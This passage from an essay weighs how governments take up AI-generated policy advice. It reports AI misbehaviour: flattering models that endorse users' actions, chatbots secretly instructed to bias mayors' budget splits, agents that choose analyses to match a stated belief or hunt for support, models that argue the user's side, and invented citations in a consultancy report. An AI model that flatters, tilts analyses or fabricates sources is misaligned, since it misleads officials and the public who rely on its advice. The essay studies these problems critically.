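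Deloitte faced modest consequences beyond the refund. By December 2025 the finance department was reviewing the firm's place on the list of approved suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025). Oberon Review reported that the Australian government also planned contract clauses making consultants fully responsible for their work whether or not they use AI. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes similar allegations over a health staffing report for a Canadian province.

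Reporters, an academic and an opposing lawyer found the errors in the American and Australian cases, not the officials who commissioned or issued the documents. Invented sources are the easiest errors to find, because anyone can search for a book that does not exist. Noticing that a text misdescribes a real study takes an expert. According to the journalist's email, Deloitte's report made this kind of error at least once, citing an article by the legal scholar Terry Carney under a false title and for a purpose that his argument did not support. The number of exposed failures is therefore a poor guide to how many there are.

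### Weaknesses in encryption

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Each company made its discovery separately during testing and told the US government before the public. They have not named the algorithms or explained their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses do not affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

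After a briefing from American officials, Britain's cyber security agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and that it concerned algorithms now in use. It too saw no immediate threat, according to the news site The Record in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026). On 2 December the US National Security Agency had urged the operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards.

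The agency issued the new notice within days of the AI system's findings, but it had been pressing for the move since 2022, and the timing alone can't show whether the findings prompted the notice. This kind of advice is unusually easy to trust because a mathematician can check a weakness in an algorithm without relying on the system that found it, which is impossible for a forecast of how voters or companies will react to a tax.

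### Deference to machines

The Australian department published Deloitte's report without noticing that it cited an invented book. This resembles automation bias, in which people accept a machine's output without checking it as they would a person's. But the department was trusting a consultancy and didn't know that AI had worked on the references. To separate trust in machines from trust in advisers generally, researchers have to give people the same advice, labelled as coming from either a machine or a person.

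*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants made a hypothetical decision about teachers' jobs using a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, while other information contradicted the prediction. Participants did not follow the algorithm more than the expert in either the first experiment (605 people) or the second (904 people).

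The second experiment also tested selective adherence, and participants were more likely to follow advice that matched an ethnic stereotype. This happened about as much with human advice as with the algorithm's. The third experiment repeated the design with 1,345 civil servants. Again there was no automation bias, but this time there was no selective adherence either. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the civil servants had become more careful after a scandal in which Dutch authorities, relying partly on an algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. That explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result, and civil servants may simply differ from the public.

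*"Just like I thought"* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) found a related pattern among 124 Dutch police officers. They trusted an AI recommendation more when it agreed with their own professional judgement, and explaining how the system reached its recommendation made no clear difference. This is less worrying than following a stereotype, because experienced officers should doubt advice that contradicts what they know. But it means the advice had the least effect when it differed from the officers' own judgement, which is when it could have added the most.

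All these experiments used a score or a short recommendation, but language models produce fluent arguments, and people can argue back. Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, asked 299 Americans, about half Republicans and half Democrats, to play a mayor dividing money between schools, welfare, public safety and veterans. Each participant then discussed the split with a chatbot and could revise it. The researchers had secretly instructed some of the chatbots to lean left or right. Participants moved towards a biased chatbot's side even when it was the opposite of their own party's, contrary to what selective adherence predicts.

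Real mayors have colleagues, voters and existing budgets, so the shift would probably be smaller in a city hall. The participants also had no stake in the money. Still, the chatbots changed spending decisions, which much evidence from human researchers has not done.

### Quality, slant and flattery

When officials ask a language model about policy, the accuracy of its answers depends heavily on the sources it has to work from. In *Careful design of Large Language Model pipelines*, Iyer and colleagues (2025) compared language models with human experts on questions about what works in nature conservation. With a well-designed search of a database of studies, the best models did about as well as the experts and were far faster. They did worse without the database.

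A subtler weakness of AI summaries is that they can overstate how widely research findings apply. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) examined 4,900 AI summaries of scientific papers. The odds of a broad generalisation that the original did not support were nearly five times as high in these summaries as in summaries written by people. For instance, a finding about one group of patients became a finding about patients in general. Asking the models to be accurate made the problem worse. Officials already give too little weight to a study's reliability, so they are unlikely to ask for qualifications that a summary omits. The models tested dated from 2023 to 2025 and have since been replaced. Newer ones may do better, although in this test the newer models did worse than the older ones.

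Findings on political slant vary with the method used. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025), in *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations*, showed more than 10,000 Americans the answers of 24 models to 30 political questions. Respondents, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as leaning left. They saw less slant when the researchers told the models to be neutral. But the study measures perceived slant, and a reader may mistake an accurate but unwelcome fact for bias.

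Anthropic used a different test in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). It asked models for help with opposing sides of the same issue, such as an essay for and an essay against a policy, and an AI grader judged whether the two answers were equally good. Four models, including two of Anthropic's, scored between 94 and 97 per cent for even-handedness, while OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89 and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66. Anthropic was grading its own products, which is reason for some suspicion, though Google's and xAI's models scored slightly higher than its own. The results of the two tests can both be right, because a model may write equally good briefs for either side and still lean one way when nobody specifies a side. Even-handedness of this sort also offers little protection against legitimation, because any minister can get a competent case for a decision already made.

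Models can be slanted on foreign policy in ways other than left or right, such as how readily they recommend escalation. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), by Jensen and colleagues, tested seven models on 400 scenarios written by experts. Alibaba's Qwen2 and two versions of Meta's Llama recommended escalation significantly more often than OpenAI's GPT-4o or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All seven treated countries differently, and often suggested less forceful action for Russia and China than for the United States and Britain. A foreign ministry would therefore get different advice in the same crisis depending on which model it used.

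Flattery, or sycophancy, is a separate problem because the slant comes from the person asking. Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than other people did, even when the users described deceiving someone. Participants rated the flattering answers as better and trusted the models that gave them more, which gives companies an incentive to keep the flattery. Companies can still reduce it when they notice it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model too flattering.

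The flattery study was about quarrels between people, so it is indirect evidence about ministers. The same effect should occur in government, because an official who asks why a circuit breaker would be catastrophic has already revealed which answer they want. Human advisers can flatter too, and Caygill's timid committees did something similar. But the committees had to guess what the government would accept, whereas chatbot users often include the answer they want in the question.

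## What the record predicts for AI-generated policy advice

Governments will probably follow AI-generated advice most often in the cases where they most often followed human advice, when one authority can act alone and cheaply, unless AI changes the features associated with high uptake. It changes only a few of them, because most are features of the decision rather than the adviser.

### Which features AI analysis has

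The gaps in the table come from comparing twelve cases and are only a rough guide. A positive number means the feature was more common where uptake was high.

| Feature | Gap (points) | With AI analysis |
|---|---|---|
| One addressee | 3.5 | No change, since law and politics settle who has to agree |
| Fits existing policy | 2.5 | Officials can ask for options that fit |
| Affordable | 2 | The analysis costs less, but the policy usually costs the same |
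| Help from those who must act | 2 | None, since an AI system has no members |
| Visible harm | 2 | No change |
| Specific decision | 1.5 | Yes, it can answer one official's exact question |
| Duty to answer | −0.5 | None, unless a government creates one |
| Repeated | −2 | Easy and almost free |

AI's clearest advantage is that it can answer an official's exact question the same day. With a capable model, SAGE's modellers or the British teams answering the Climate Change Committee could have had first estimates within hours.

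Officials control how often a model repeats its advice, which limits any advantage from repetition. The Climate Change Committee could keep raising overheating in buildings because it had to report every year, but a model that waits for a prompt doesn't raise a subject nobody asks about. Officials can also ask only for options that fit current policy. They would then follow more of the advice, but it would have little influence on their decisions.

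An AI system has no standing of its own either. Policymakers in the school enrolment experiment valued a local expert's recommendation highly. A model has no local experience, so people may ignore its advice even when it is good. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at West Point, the American military academy, with 1,592 members of the public. The public followed wrong advice from an algorithm in 9 per cent of trials and the cadets in 3.9 per cent, but both groups ignored correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. Neither group resembles a cabinet, so this is only a hint that officials may trust AI too little as well as too much.

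Human advisers often help carry out what they recommend, as the industry engineers on the ozone panels did. An AI system has no members who could do that, or who could resign in protest as most of Poland's Medical Council did. Officials can replace one model with another without anyone noticing, so an AI system fits Koppl and colleagues' picture of a docile adviser better than any of their six cases does.

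Officials can also keep asking an AI system until they like the answer. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) gave AI agents the same survey data and asked whether immigration affects support for the welfare state. A short paragraph in each agent's instructions gave it a favourable or unfavourable view of immigration. Each agent then fitted 100 statistical models and chose one to report. Agents with opposite beliefs tended to reach opposite conclusions, and the gap between them was 72 per cent as large as the gap among human research teams who had used the same data. Some of the gap remained after the researchers scrambled the data so that immigration had no relation to attitudes. An analysis took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68, so an official could buy 60 of them for about $100.

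In Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, which covers nearly 5,000 runs on three datasets, telling the model that a hypothesis was plausible or implausible had only a modest effect on its verdict. Encouraging it to hunt for support had a large effect. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher with the most encouraging prompt than with the most sceptical. Stated beliefs mattered less than in the study by Miao and colleagues, perhaps because that study made every agent try 100 models, which left more room for choice. In the first round of ten models, opposite beliefs made almost no difference to those agents' results. For a ministry, a long search is probably more dangerous than an opinion in the question.

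Officials can also get agreement without using statistics. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, asked six models for help with 50 public policy questions and told them which side the user leaned towards. Three models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, mostly argued for the user's side. Grok 4.6 leaned towards the side it had picked when the researchers forced it to choose. Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer reached no verdict in about 88 per cent of their replies. An official who dislikes one model's answer can therefore try another.

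### Predictions, and what would refute them

Officials will adopt AI analysis quickly where someone soon checks its output against events and where it fits work the office already does. The supporting case is the US National Hurricane Center, whose work meets both conditions. Good scores alone are not enough, since American cities adopted only one of the 23 new messages that had clearly worked.

This prediction would be wrong if offices that already rely on computer forecasts ignored an AI model that had beaten their own forecasts for two or three years. It would also be wrong if unscored analysis, such as AI-written option papers, spread through government just as fast. The second outcome is a serious possibility because staff can use a chatbot without anyone deciding to adopt it.

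Better analysis will change little where governments fear political damage, as they did over the Dutch mortgage limit and Britain's fossil-fuel boilers. If AI-written recommendations require new money or sacrifices that voters would notice, governments will probably continue to accept between 20 and 40 per cent of them, as they did when people wrote the advice. This prediction would be wrong if governments accepted well over half of such recommendations for several years, with no change of government or new source of funds.

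There are two reasons to doubt this prediction. Chatbots changed how people divided an imaginary city budget, although those people didn't answer to voters. AI might also make the policy itself cheaper. If a model found savings in home heating as large as those that halon users made, ministers would face a different decision.

Where prompts stay private, ministers will more often use AI advice to justify decisions they have already made. The replacement of the American vaccine committee supports this prediction, though in that case a judge could at least examine who the new members were. Outsiders who see only a finished AI analysis cannot tell how many others officials threw away. Records obtained through freedom of information requests or a public inquiry could refute the prediction if they showed that officials usually asked before they had decided and kept the first answer, or that analyses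 with private prompts contradicted ministers as often as analyses with published ones. The evidence so far is indirect, because the experiments show that selecting among analyses takes little effort and works, but nobody has caught a minister doing it.

### An illustrative calculation

Suppose an AI system makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are sound, meaning that they would do more good than harm. Suppose officials accept 23 per cent of both the sound and the unsound ones, which is the Climate Change Committee's rate, and carry out whatever they accept. They then adopt 80 × 0.23 = 18.4 sound recommendations and 20 × 0.23 = 4.6 unsound ones. The other rows of the table change one assumption each. The last three columns give the net benefit if each sound measure does one unit of good and each unsound measure does one, three or five units of harm.

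| Assumptions | Sound adopted | Unsound adopted | Net, harm of 1 | Net, harm of 3 | Net, harm of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% sound, 23% accepted | 18.4 | 4.6 | 13.8 | 4.6 | −4.6 |
| 95% sound, 23% accepted | 21.9 | 1.2 | 20.7 | 18.4 | 16.1 |
| 80% sound, 40% accepted | 32 | 8 | 24 | 8 | −8 |

Raising acceptance of advice helps more than raising its soundness only if mistakes do little harm. Once an unsound measure does about one and a half times as much harm as a sound one does good, raising soundness to 95 per cent is worth more than raising acceptance to 40 per cent. Once it does more than four times as much harm, every rise in acceptance makes things worse. A badly worded tax reminder probably does little harm, because a city can change it the next month. The IMF's advice in favour of light financial regulation was far more harmful, and the countries that ignored it fared better.

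The assumption that officials accept good and bad advice at the same rate is crude but not absurd, because officials in the experiments gave too little weight to how reliable a study was. If officials could tell good advice from bad, checking it would improve results as much as using a better system. Officials who accepted 22 of the 80 sound recommendations and one of the 20 unsound ones would do almost exactly as well as officials using the 95 per cent system at the same acceptance rate of 23 per cent.

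AI makes such checking harder because it produces more advice to check. If a system produces 1,000 recommendations instead of 100, officials have a tenth of the time for each. The calculation also assumes that errors are spread evenly. If ten departments use the same model, they may all make the same mistake in the same month, much as the IMF's staff did when they shared a view of how markets behave.

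### Adviser, official or tool?

The predictions so far treat an AI system as a kind of committee that presents a recommendation for an official to accept or refuse. According to the Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid announces changes in the UAE government*, the United Arab Emirates planned to give its National Artificial Intelligence System a formal role of this kind, as an advisory member of the cabinet and of the boards of all federal bodies from January 2026.

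Most governments don't use AI as they would an expert committee, and many people who write about it reject the comparison. In *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models*, Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha (2026) compare a language model to a calculator, except that it returns a plausible answer rather than an exact one. They argue that a named person has to answer for the work because a tool cannot be an author. The Institute for Government's *Policy making in the era of artificial intelligence* treats the model more like a junior colleague, and argues that checking its work is much like checking another official's. On either view, AI can shape a decision without anyone recording that the decision followed AI advice.

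Some evidence suggests that AI has entered government writing in this way. Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, ran a commercial detector over more than 3,000 public documents from ten American and Chinese official sources. The detector flagged almost nothing from 2021, but by 2026 four of the ten sources had clear signs of AI writing. The average share of flagged text was then about 5 per cent in the American sources and 7 per cent in the Chinese ones. The American signal came mainly from an army journal and research news, with none in White House science releases or in AI-related notices of new rules. In China, the internet regulator, which writes rules on AI, had one of the strongest signals. Detectors can miss text that someone has edited, and the maker of this one helped pay for the study. It is also impossible to tell from a flagged paragraph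 whether AI supplied the argument or only the wording.

Official records miss much of this use. Britain's defence ministry lets officials use approved AI tools to help draft policy and holds them responsible for the result, according to Parallel Parliament's *Ministry of Defence* (2026), a copy of a minister's written answer. But the ministry keeps no central record of which policy documents involved AI, Thomas (2026) reported in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*. Canada published a register of 409 government AI systems in November 2025. Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), in *Bureaucratic Silences*, found that 86 per cent were for internal use, and that the entries focus on technical features and largely omit the judgement staff exercise in using the systems.

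AI advice can influence officials even when they accept no recommendation. If a model lists four options for a new tax and leaves out a fifth, it has influenced the official who chooses among the four, but a count of accepted recommendations will miss the effect. The Institute for Government warns that a first draft can favour some political principles over others without the official noticing. Pradhan and colleagues found a mechanism for this. Across 220 questions on policy and other contested subjects, replies criticised the user's position one-sidedly 46 per cent of the time when the model had picked the opposite side, and 16 per cent when it had picked the same one. In 85 per cent of the critical replies, there was no sign that the model had a view of its own. Filgueiras (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy*, likewise argues that AI changes how governments build knowledge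 without handing policy over to machines.

The objection is right that acceptance rates of 23 or 78 per cent cannot predict the influence of a model that drafts the paper containing the recommendation. It is less certain how far AI has taken on this role. According to *Generative artificial intelligence in policy analysis* (2026), British think tanks use AI mostly for menial tasks and publishing, and people still come up with the ideas.

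But some human advisers have worked this way too. The Treasury paper that called a circuit breaker "catastrophic" was unpublished internal advice, and it probably mattered more in September 2020 than much of what SAGE published. IMF staff influenced governments for years through routine reports that left risks out. These cases suggest that hidden advice escapes correction for longer, but they give no reason to think it overcomes political resistance. An AI-drafted proposal still has to get past other departments, the Treasury and the voters.

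The comparison with staff weakens the prediction about scoring, because people can adopt a drafting tool long before anyone has tested its judgement. It also changes the prediction about legitimation, because a minister can't gain authority from hidden AI work. A minister who wants that benefit has to mention the AI, and journalists can then ask for the prompts.

### Arrangements for using AI advice

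Official guidance already requires a person to take responsibility. British officials who use AI to draft advice to ministers must read the draft and check its sources, according to Parallel Parliament's *Ministers* (2026). New Zealand's Ministry for Regulation (2025) aims to keep ownership of its advice and responsibility for it. The British culture department does not allow any decision to rest on AI output alone, according to Parallel Parliament's *Department for Culture, Media and Sport*. These rules don't explain how outsiders could tell whether officials had checked properly. Five arrangements from the cases of human expert advice could help.

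The easiest safeguard is to fix the question in advance. The FDA puts a precise question to its committee before the members meet, and a department could do the same with a model, using neutral wording and a set number of runs. The drawback is less flexibility, which is serious in a crisis, when the first question is often the wrong one. Long conversations are a particular risk. Research cited in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) found two to three times as much flattery under sustained argument as in response to a single question. Leaving out the official's opinion may not be enough either, because a model can still infer from the official's identity what they want to hear. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) treats this problem separately from stated opinions.

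Fixing the question in advance still leaves room for bias. When Miao and colleagues repeated their experiment with the quantity to estimate chosen beforehand, agents with opposite beliefs still disagreed. Whoever writes the question also has a lot of power. For example, American methyl bromide growers benefited from an exemption test that their government had helped to shape.

Publishing prompts and outputs would reveal the analyses that officials discard. Bertran and colleagues want researchers to disclose prompts as routinely as code and data. The Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government’s conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026) argues on democratic grounds that the public is as entitled to know the prompts as to know who helped make a policy. Publication would make officials less candid. Someone who expects to see a prompt in a newspaper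 may not ask what would happen if a hospital closed, even when the government ought to know. Publishing after the decision, as with SAGE's minutes from mid-2020, would reduce this problem. If officials published only the final exchange, the discarded analyses would stay hidden, so the software would have to log every run automatically, and staff could still avoid the log by using a private account.

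Partial disclosure rules have large gaps. Australia's Department of Finance tells staff to disclose AI that significantly influences policy or advice, but exempts routine drafting and summarising that a colleague has reviewed, even though a model can omit a policy option when it summarises. Ireland is stricter. *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs* (Hosford, 2026) reports that civil servants may use some AI tools, but not to generate answers to members of parliament or journalists. This ban is simple, but outsiders mostly have to rely on departments' assurances that staff obey it.

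A duty to act or explain would require a named official to follow an AI recommendation or give reasons for refusing. It might make people check more carefully, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias seems to vary with accountability, as well as with the task and the interface. Writing reasons takes time, so the duty would be practical only for recommendations that reach a minister. It could also make officials less careful. If refusing takes a page of reasons and accepting takes only a signature, tired officials will accept, and the calculation above shows the harm this can do. Officials should therefore have to explain acceptance too. Germany received the top grade after setting neither of the borrowing limits it was asked for, which suggests that the value of an explanation depends on who judges it. Officials can now have a model write a fluent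 reason in seconds, so a good explanation is weaker evidence of careful thought than it was in 2019.

To score a system's forecasts, someone has to record a probability and a date for each one before the outcome is known. Twenty scored answers would usually be enough to tell a system that is right 95 per cent of the time from one that is right 80 per cent of the time. The better system would get at least 19 right about 74 per cent of the time, and the worse one about 7 per cent. The Hurricane Center can collect twenty scored forecasts in about a week of busy weather. A ministry planning a pension reform may wait ten years for one result, and by then the developer will have replaced the model several times. Officials could also keep the score high by asking easy questions, much as the FDA can avoid consulting its committees when it expects unwelcome advice.

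Expert review is the most expensive arrangement, and reviewers need the full log because they will miss the main problem if they see only the final report. When Miao and colleagues gave summaries of 40 AI analyses to reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics, a majority of reviewers found no major error in 31 of them, including analyses with opposite conclusions. Bertran and colleagues' AI auditor, which read complete transcripts, rejected 57 per cent of the runs whose prompts encouraged the most aggressive search for support, compared with 23 per cent of those with neutral prompts.

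Miao and colleagues also propose a cheap statistical check. A reviewer has AI agents run many defensible analyses of the same question, then calculates what share gave a result at least as extreme as the reported one. If only 3 of 100 did, someone probably went looking for that result. A hundred runs would cost about $170 at their prices. When they applied the method to the human immigration study, 13.5 per cent of the published analyses fell in the most extreme 5 per cent. However, the agents may share a blind spot, in which case the unusual analysis could be the right one. A person who knows the subject still has to judge whether it is.

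Governments may find such people harder to produce. The Institute for Government points out that junior officials have traditionally learned a subject by gathering and summarising evidence, the work that language models now do fastest, and suggests reserving some of that work for them. Training Journal's *Generative AI rollout in government*, by people who train officials, recommends first drafting a ministerial briefing without AI. That gives up some of the time AI would have saved, and a department under pressure to cut costs will be tempted to skip it.
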